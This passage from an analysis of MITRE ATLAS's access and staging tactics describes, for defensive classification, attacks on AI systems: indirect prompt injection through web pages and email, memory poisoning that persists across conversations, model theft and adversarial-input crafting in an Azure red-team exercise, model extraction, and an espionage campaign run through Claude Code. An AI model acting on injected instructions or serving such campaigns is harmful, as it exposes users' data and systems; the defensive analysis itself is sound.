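- **AI-Enabled Product or Service** comes closer when strangers can send a product its input. Silent Break's researchers reached Proofpoint's model by sending emails, and an attacker can reach an email assistant in the same way. But the owner of a web page waits for someone else's product to visit.
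- **Full AI Model Access** helps the attacker write the text but does not deliver it.
- **Physical Environment Access** is the most similar. MITRE describes an attacker who influences a model "through access to wherever the data is being collected", which is what a malicious page does. The technique is limited to the physical world, however. It would cover an instruction on a poster that a robot's camera reads, but not the same sentence on a website.

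The tactic's definition is broad enough to cover all of these cases, because it includes access as a way of getting data into a model, but its techniques haven't kept up. All four access techniques date from 13 May 2021, before ChatGPT existed, although Cunningham and Dotter count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project that expanded ATLAS's coverage of agents and language models.

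ATLAS instead records how the text reaches the model. MITRE revised its guidance in July 2026, and the classification now depends largely on who controls the source of the text.

| Where the malicious text comes from | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| A website the attacker controls | Drive-by Compromise | Initial Access |
| The victim's email, shared documents or support tickets, if outsiders can submit text | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Initial Access and Persistence |
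| A trusted database or other source that an agent consults through a tool | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Persistence |
| A malicious tool that alters its own results | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Runtime Response | Persistence |

Initial Access describes these attacks much better than it describes a paying customer's use of an API, because text from an outsider crosses a boundary into a system that can read private files or send money. Hiding that text also fits an ordinary ATT&CK tactic. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre, reproduces ATT&CK guidance on attackers who use invisible characters to hide prompt injections in emails and documents.

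Still, these entries leave out the attacker's level of access. An attacker using indirect prompt injection can choose part of the input but can't observe the output. They may learn whether the attack worked only if the agent does something visible from outside, such as sending an email or loading an image from the attacker's server. An operator can limit what the attacker learns by restricting which addresses the agent may contact. Recording that an attacker sees no output is therefore as useful as recording that they see a classifier's detailed scores.

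### Instructions that remain in memory

Many assistants store notes about a user and add them to the input in later conversations. If an injected instruction gets the assistant to save the attacker's text as a note, that text enters the input of each later conversation. This changes the assistant's behaviour without changing the model's weights, and starting a new conversation doesn't remove the note.

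MITRE calls this AI Agent Context Poisoning and files it under Persistence. It has one sub-technique for memory and another for threads, where the instruction lasts only as long as the conversation. If several colleagues share an agent in a chat channel, one message can change how it answers all of them.

Persistence fits memory poisoning better than it fits buying an expired domain to poison a future dataset, since the attacker has already affected a working system and wants the effect to last. But a poisoned memory can also prepare for a later attack. The stored note might tell the agent to act only when the user mentions an invoice, much like a backdoor that activates only on its trigger. ATLAS lists backdoors in a model's weights under both Persistence and AI Attack Staging, but poisoned memory only under Persistence. In practice, defenders can read and delete a suspicious note, which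 they can't do with a weight.

### When AI is the attacker's tool

AI Attack Staging contains two techniques in which the victim may have no AI. In Generate Deepfakes, which MITRE added in October 2025, attackers use generative AI to make realistic images, video, audio or text. In Generate Malicious Commands, which MITRE added a month later, they use a language model to write commands for a computer. MITRE labels both techniques "realized".

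Deepfakes belong in AI Attack Staging when the attacker makes a video to fool a face recognition model, because the video prepares an attack on that model and may be tailored to its checks. Using a cloned voice to persuade an accountant to transfer money is an attack on a person. MITRE covers such calls under Deepfake-Assisted Phishing, a sub-technique listed under Initial Access and Lateral Movement. It labels the sub-technique "feasible", the level for techniques shown to work in research settings, although the entry cites reports of real frauds, including one that allegedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

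The technique Generate Malicious Commands fits AI Attack Staging less well. MITRE's example is LAMEHUG, malware from the Russian hacking group APT28 that used a model hosted on Hugging Face but didn't target it. The technique also isn't limited to preparation, since MITRE describes attackers who generate commands dynamically and adapt them to each environment. Those attackers are already carrying out the attack, and ATLAS has the tactic Execution for running commands.

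ATLAS classifies other uses of AI as a tool by what the attacker achieves. Using a language model to trick people into revealing passwords falls under phishing, and launching an agent inside a victim's network falls under Execution. MITRE could argue that defenders need to watch for the use discussed here somewhere, and that a tactic with "AI" in its name is an obvious place. An attacker can also use a language model that the victim already runs. The requests then blend in with normal traffic, and the victim's AI team may be the one to notice.

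Writing a prompt to attack a model counts as Resource Development, while using a model to write commands for attacking an ordinary computer counts as AI Attack Staging. This is nearly the reverse of what the tactic's definition suggests.

### Recording AI-assisted attacks in ATT&CK

An analysis by Anthropic suggests that most uses of AI as a tool don't need their own tactic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They assigned all 13,873 observed actions to techniques in ATT&CK version 18, covering all 14 ATT&CK tactics.

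The most common technique was Develop Capabilities, which 574 accounts (69%) used, mostly to write malware. About 65% used Claude to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts used Claude for Lateral Movement, but they had the highest average risk scores of any group defined by a technique or tactic. In ATT&CK, AI-written malware falls under Resource Development, the same tactic as human-written malware. An analyst can add a note to record whether a model wrote it.

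Guru and colleagues chose these accounts because they had enough detail to map the techniques, which weakens the perfect match with ATT&CK as evidence. Activity that was hard to describe in ATT&CK's terms may never have entered the sample. The accounts had also broken Anthropic's rules on cyberattacks, so the study is informative about how attackers use AI as a tool but provides little evidence about attacks on models, such as using Claude's answers to copy it.

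Even within the sample, the mapping did not capture what the researchers considered most dangerous. A group they call GTG-1002 ran an espionage campaign, disclosed in November 2025, that received the maximum risk score of 100. The campaign used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, linked the techniques together. The agent mapped networks, exploited a flaw in a web server, collected keys and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems, largely without waiting for instructions. People chose the overall direction and controlled the final theft of data.

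Guru and colleagues report that ATT&CK had no identifiers for this kind of autonomous orchestration. The two ATLAS tactics wouldn't supply one either, because GTG-1002 accessed Claude to use it as a tool, not to attack it, and the software the group built around the agent wasn't preparation for an attack on a model. The nearest ATLAS technique is probably Deploy AI Agent, but it covers agents launched in the victim's environment, and the group ran Claude Code on its own machine.

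In June, Anthropic was discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could cover such behaviour, and version 20 has since added AI-enabled techniques. Adding another technique may not be enough, because most of GTG-1002's individual actions already had ATT&CK numbers, but those numbers didn't show whether a person or an AI chose the next action.

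## Whether the order of the tactics matches real attacks

A list of techniques doesn't show how an attacker combined them, which is why the GTG-1002 campaign looked unremarkable in ATT&CK. The matrix's only information about sequence is the order of its columns. In the July 2026 data, AI Model Access is the fourth of 16 columns, right after Initial Access. AI Attack Staging is the thirteenth, after Collection and before Command and Control, in which the attacker communicates with systems they have taken over. If the columns were a timeline, an attacker would break in, reach the model, work through eight other tactics, and only then prepare the attack on the model.

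### What MITRE means by the order

In its FAQ for ATT&CK, whose format ATLAS shares, MITRE describes tactics as unordered and says that an intrusion need not include all of them. But in the ATLAS data file, MITRE gives each tactic a position from 1 to 16 through a relation called "sequences", which suggests a timeline. MITRE's website has also introduced the ATLAS matrix as a progression from left to right.

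The tactic definitions explain some of the column order but don't require attackers to follow it. Under Collection, MITRE notes that attackers often go on to steal the data or "use the collected information to stage future operations", which is a reason to put AI Attack Staging in the next column. The definition of AI Model Access allows for attackers who return to the model at several points in an attack.

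MITRE also records the order of real attacks separately from the order of the columns. Each step in an ATLAS case study has its own number and a "leads-to" field that points to the next step, so an analyst can record an attack in whatever order it happened. It therefore seems fair to read the columns as a typical order. A single attack that departs from that order doesn't refute it, but the order should at least fit many of the cases in MITRE's own collection.

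### A red-team exercise on Azure

The Microsoft red team that stole a model and later used an exposed API was trying to disrupt an internal service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. MITRE records eight steps but not which ones the defenders noticed, so the last column lists what a company could normally observe.

| Step | What the team did | Tactic and its column | What the owner could observe |
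|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gathered information about the model | Reconnaissance (1) | Usually nothing |
| 2 | Entered the network with a valid account | Initial Access (3) | A login |
| 3 | Found the model file and training data | Collection (12) | Searches and file access |
| 4 | Took both out of the network | Exfiltration (15) | An outgoing transfer |
| 5 | Calculated adversarial inputs on the stolen model | AI Attack Staging (13) | Nothing |
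| 6 | Reached the running model through an exposed API | AI Model Access (4) | A connection to the API |
| 7 | Submitted the inputs to check that they worked | AI Attack Staging (13) | The queries and the model's answers |
| 8 | Submitted them again to achieve its goal | Impact (16) | The same queries, and a service that misbehaves |

The team moved left across the columns twice, from Exfiltration to AI Attack Staging and then to AI Model Access. This attack could not have followed the column order, because the team had to take the model out of the network before it could craft the inputs offline. An attacker could craft them on the victim's machines instead, which would fit the order better, but would then no longer be working unobserved.

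The team probably chose to connect to the API after crafting the data. The calculation didn't depend on the API, so they could have connected on the first day. Only the verification needed both the API and the crafted data. Neither a numbered list of steps nor the columns of a matrix show whether an attack required a particular order or the attackers just happened to follow it.

The order also depends on whether MITRE counts having a stolen model as AI Model Access. In another case, researchers from Skyld extracted models from the Google Photos app for Android. MITRE's record of that case lists Collection and Exfiltration, then Full AI Model Access, then white-box crafting. The Microsoft team also had the complete model after step 4, but the record of its exercise has no Full AI Model Access entry. If it did, AI Model Access would come both before and after the crafting, and the exercise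 would no longer be an example of staging before access.

### The order in five other cases

The following table gives the order of tactics in five cases, again with column numbers. Consecutive steps under the same tactic count as one.

| Case | Order of tactics |
|---|---|
| Machine translation | Reconnaissance (1), Resource Development (2), AI Model Access (4), AI Attack Staging (13), Impact (16), AI Attack Staging (13), Impact (16) |
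| Proofpoint | Discovery (10), AI Model Access (4), AI Attack Staging (13), Impact (16) |
| Cylance | Reconnaissance (1), AI Model Access (4), Discovery (10), Resource Development (2), AI Attack Staging (13), Defense Evasion (8) |
| Camera hijack in Shanghai | Reconnaissance (1), Resource Development (2), AI Model Access (4), Initial Access (3), Impact (16) |
| VirusTotal | Resource Development (2), AI Attack Staging (13), Initial Access (3), Persistence (6) |

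None of the five cases follows the matrix's left-to-right order throughout, but AI Model Access comes before AI Attack Staging in the three that contain both. In the translation and Proofpoint cases, staging follows immediately because the researchers needed only the model's answers to train a copy.

The attack in the translation case reaches Impact, the last column of the matrix, and then returns to AI Attack Staging, an earlier one. MITRE counts copying the model as a harm in itself, the theft of intellectual property, and the researchers then used the copy to craft adversarial inputs.

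MITRE lists no staging step in the Shanghai case, although the men had to make a video before they could show it to the face recognition service. It records only that they obtained the software to make the video, which counts as Resource Development. In the similar exercise by iProov's red team, MITRE files making the video under AI Attack Staging, before AI Model Access. If MITRE classified the Shanghai case the same way, staging would come before access there too.

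### How often access comes first

The July data contains 68 case studies. Both tactics appear in 14 of the first 64, and AI Model Access comes first in 11 of those. AI Attack Staging comes first in the Azure exercise, iProov's exercise, and a case about ProKYC, a deepfake tool that its makers sell to criminals. Another 14 cases include only AI Model Access, eight include only AI Attack Staging, and 28 include neither.

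When both tactics occur, they usually appear in the same order as in the ATLAS matrix, but closer together than the matrix places them. In all 11 cases, at most two steps separate the first access from the first staging, and in four there is no step between them.

Only two of the 14 cases follow the matrix from left to right throughout. One is Microsoft's exercise with the automated system that kept altering an image. The other concerns Storm-2139, a group that used stolen credentials to sell access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. In the staging step of that case, customers generated abusive images, including sexual images of celebrities. The customers were paying for these images, not preparing an attack on a model, and the step counts as staging only because MITRE lists Generate Deepfakes under AI Attack Staging.

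The order of the neighbouring columns Initial Access and AI Model Access fits the cases worse. Of the 28 cases that include AI Model Access, 10 have no Initial Access step. In the other 18, Initial Access comes first 7 times and AI Model Access 11 times. Some attackers had to fool a model to get in, as the men in Shanghai did. Others first studied a product as ordinary users. Zenity's researchers, for example, probed Microsoft 365 Copilot and tested prompts on a separate instance before they emailed the finished text to the victim.

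The cases suggest that both orders are possible, but the counts are weak evidence of how often real attackers use each one. MITRE selects cases to illustrate techniques, and at least 11 of the 14 cases with both tactics are exercises, in which a team picks its own steps. The ProKYC record describes how a criminal could use the tool, not what one did. Nine of the 14 are also among the 17 oldest cases, from when ATLAS mainly covered classifiers. Of the 26 newest cases in the count, 19 include neither tactic, and all 19 involve language models or agents. A different choice by an analyst can also reverse the order, as the Azure and Shanghai cases show.

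### Kill chains that put preparation elsewhere

The best-known kill chain comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns and Intrusion Kill Chains* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides an intrusion into seven stages. In the second, weaponization, the attacker combines an exploit with a remote-control program in something they can deliver, such as a PDF file. They do this on their own machine, before the victim receives anything.

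A transfer attack with a public proxy fits this order better than it fits ATLAS's. The attacker crafts the image and delivers it, and the model then produces a wrong output. A query-based search doesn't fit, because each output from the target determines the next input, so weaponization and delivery alternate. Hutchins and colleagues link repeated intrusions into campaigns, but treating each query as a separate intrusion would describe the search poorly, since a single search could become a campaign of a thousand intrusions.

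NVIDIA's AI Kill Chain (2025) divides attacks on applications built on language models into five stages. In "recon", the attacker maps the application, often by probing it and watching how it responds. In "poison", the attacker places malicious input where the model will process it, and in "hijack", the model acts on that input. The remaining stages are "persist" and "impact", and a branch called "iterate/pivot" covers attackers who use their control of an agent to reach more data and tools.

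Nassi, Schneier and colleagues proposed a kill chain in 2026 for "promptware", their word for malicious prompts that behave like malware. The chain starts when the prompt enters the model's input, and a jailbreak follows. Reconnaissance comes only after that, because the hijacked assistant can find out which data and tools it has.

| Sequence | Stages | Where preparation goes | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
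| Lockheed Martin | Reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, actions on objectives | Before delivery | None within one intrusion |
| NVIDIA | Recon, poison, hijack, persist, impact | Mostly in recon and poison | Yes, through iterate/pivot |
| Promptware | Initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, actions on objective | Before the first stage | A prompt that spreads can start the chain again in another system |
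| ATLAS | 16 tactics | Resource Development (2) and AI Attack Staging (13) | None in the matrix |

All three kill chains put preparation near the start or before the first step. ATLAS also puts it early when the attack is a prompt, since LLM Prompt Crafting belongs to Resource Development. But ATLAS puts the attacks in AI Attack Staging, such as crafting adversarial images on a proxy model, thirteenth, while Lockheed Martin's scheme would put them second.

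The newer chains are easier to read as timelines partly because they cover less. Neither has a separate stage for training a proxy, and the promptware chain leaves out writing and testing the prompt. These omissions may be acceptable to a defender who runs a chatbot, because the attacker often does this work elsewhere. The chains are less useful to the operator of a malware classifier, whose attackers may do most of their preparation by querying the classifier.

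### Recording branches and repetition

The "leads-to" field in the ATLAS data is a list that could hold several next steps, but in the first 64 cases it never holds more than one, so these records can't show where an attack branches. For example, researchers showed that instructions hidden in a calendar invitation or an email could make Google's assistant Gemini delete appointments, operate lights or a boiler, or stream video over Zoom. MITRE records these alternatives as a single sequence of 20 steps, as if the attacker had to delete an appointment before controlling the boiler.

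MITRE's records omit loops in the same way. Researchers planted a self-copying prompt in an AI email assistant, and the prompt spreads from one assistant to the next. In MITRE's record of the attack, however, the copying leads only to the leak of private data, not back to a new victim.

When attackers repeat a step, MITRE lists it again. Zenity's researchers attacked a customer service agent by emailing it prompts, learned from its behaviour which data and tools it had, and then wrote a better prompt. The record therefore lists prompt crafting and prompt injection twice each. Listing every repeat is clear enough for two rounds but would be impractical for a search with a thousand queries. In Microsoft's image exercise, MITRE instead covers the whole automated search in one step.

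Attack Flow, a format from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, can represent more of this. MITRE's *Blog Posts* page describes version 4 as a way to turn evidence from an incident into connected flows. An analyst draws each action as a box, labels it with a technique, and connects it to whatever it made possible. Where branches meet, an operator marks whether the attacker needed all of them (AND) or only one (OR). A condition can lead to different actions depending on whether it is true. As a flow, the Azure exercise could look like this:

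1. The valid account leads to the theft of the model, and the theft leads to the offline crafting.
2. On a separate branch, the team gains access to the API.
3. An AND operator joins the branches, because the team needs both the finished inputs and the API to verify the attack.
4. A condition follows the verification. If the inputs work, the team carries out the attack. If they don't, it starts another round of crafting.

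This version shows that the crafting and the API access don't depend on each other, and that the test could have failed. For a long query-based search, an analyst could draw one action and note in its description how many queries were made and over what period.

A flow takes more work than a list and needs better evidence. Published accounts often omit failed attempts and whether one step depended on another. The red teaming guidance that MITRE added to ATLAS in July 2026 could help, because testers who follow it record failed attacks and deviations from the test plan as well as successful attacks. Even with a better diagram, the analyst would still have to choose one tactic for a query that both accesses the model and helps craft the attack, or draw the query twice.

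### NIST's categories without a sequence

NIST's scheme, in both Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 edition and Hamin's draft, classifies an attack by life-cycle stage, goal, capability and knowledge, so it has no columns to put in order. The goal can be to make the system unavailable (availability), make it give wrong outputs (integrity) or obtain confidential information (privacy). Vassilev and colleagues add misuse for generative models. NIST also has a grey-box level for partial knowledge, between white-box and black-box.

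The table applies both schemes to an evasion attack, an extraction attack and a poisoning attack from the ATLAS cases.

| Attack | Tactics in ATLAS | Properties under NIST's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion: the Azure exercise | Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Collection, Exfiltration, AI Attack Staging, AI Model Access, AI Attack Staging, Impact | Deployment stage; integrity or availability; control of inputs and query access; white-box knowledge |
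| Extraction: the campaigns against Claude that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 | Resource Development, AI Model Access, Exfiltration, Impact | Deployment stage; privacy; query access; black-box knowledge |
| Poisoning: VirusTotal | Resource Development, AI Attack Staging, Initial Access, Persistence | Training stage; unknown goal; control of some training data; unknown knowledge |

NIST's scheme doesn't show how the team's knowledge of the model changed during the Azure exercise. The team presumably knew little about the model at first and had white-box knowledge after stealing it, but a single label covers only one of these situations. The scheme also omits the valid account and the file transfer, which ordinary security staff had the best chance of noticing. ATLAS includes those steps but is less exact about the goal. Its Impact tactic covers both integrity violations, which evasion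 normally causes, and attacks on availability, which would include the service disruption MITRE describes as the aim.

The campaigns against Claude fit ATLAS's order because their four tactics run from left to right. The ATLAS record also includes the use of proxy services and fraudulent accounts, which the term "query access" would leave out. It omits the attackers' level of knowledge, so a reader has to infer from the technique that they received only what the API returned. Vassilev and colleagues classify model extraction as a privacy attack, an unintuitive label when the victim is a company and the secret is how well its model reasons.

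The essential fact in the VirusTotal case is that the uploader controlled some of the training data. NIST's scheme records this in one phrase, while ATLAS splits it between Initial Access and Persistence. But NIST's scheme also requires the attacker's goal, and nobody knows what the uploader wanted. An analyst can record the upload in ATLAS without explaining its ultimate purpose, though choosing a tactic for each step still involves some guesswork about intent.

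An analyst could combine the two schemes by noting the attacker's knowledge and capabilities at each step of an ATLAS record. In the Azure exercise, the knowledge entry would change to white-box at step 4, just before the crafting that depended on that knowledge.

### What defenders can do with a sequence

Knowing which step an attacker can't replace helps defenders more than knowing which tactic comes first. The classic argument for a kill chain is that stopping one stage stops everything after it. In the Azure exercise, stopping the theft would have prevented the white-box crafting of adversarial inputs, but the team could still have searched for such inputs by querying the exposed API, or crafted them on a proxy model. Closing the API would have been more effective against this attack, because both the verification and the final step went through it.

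A column's position also doesn't reliably show how far an attack has progressed. An operator might notice thousands of nearly identical images arriving at an API and record this as AI Attack Staging. If the team treats the 13th column as a late stage, it may start looking for an intruder who has already moved through the network and collected files, when the attacker could be an ordinary customer. Conversely, an image crafted on a public proxy model may reach the operator without any earlier warning, so a lack of alerts in the first 12 columns doesn't rule out an attack.

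Attacks leave evidence at different times depending on the method, so a defender can prepare for each method, but not with a single timeline. The Azure team left evidence of a login, file access and a transfer before it crafted anything, then left no more until it used the API. In a query-based search, crafting the attack produces many log entries. When an attacker poisons a public dataset, the first evidence may be on a third party's website long before the victim downloads the dataset.

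Sequences are more useful for attack exercises. MITRE (2026) reports that its Secure AI project has developed guidance and playbook structures for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The code lets a team swap in different models, and MITRE plans to connect it to Caldera, its tool for automating such exercises. A playbook needs an order that works for one particular attack. The order for the Azure exercise has to come from the case record, because a script that followed the order of the matrix columns would try to craft inputs offline on a model it hadn't yet taken.

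A team could also use the matrix as a checklist and ignore its order, which is closer to how MITRE describes tactics in ATT&CK. An entry for every column can still give a false sense of security. According to a summary on MITRE's blog, a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon found that high coverage of ATT&CK techniques can hide gaps in defenders' ability to detect the different ways of carrying them out. The same could easily happen with Craft Adversarial Data, where a detector for repeated queries covers one way of finding an adversarial input but misses inputs that attackers calculate offline.

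To detect a step, a defender has to know what traces it leaves, and D3FEND has little of this information for these two tactics. In August 2026, its entries for Create Proxy AI Model and three of the access techniques still had no artifacts. MITRE's *AI Attack Staging*, the D3FEND page for that tactic, repeats and links to the ATLAS definition but adds no defences.

Defenders can fill in part of this themselves. The artifacts of API access are the account, the queries and the answers, while those of model theft are the model file, the login and the outgoing transfer.
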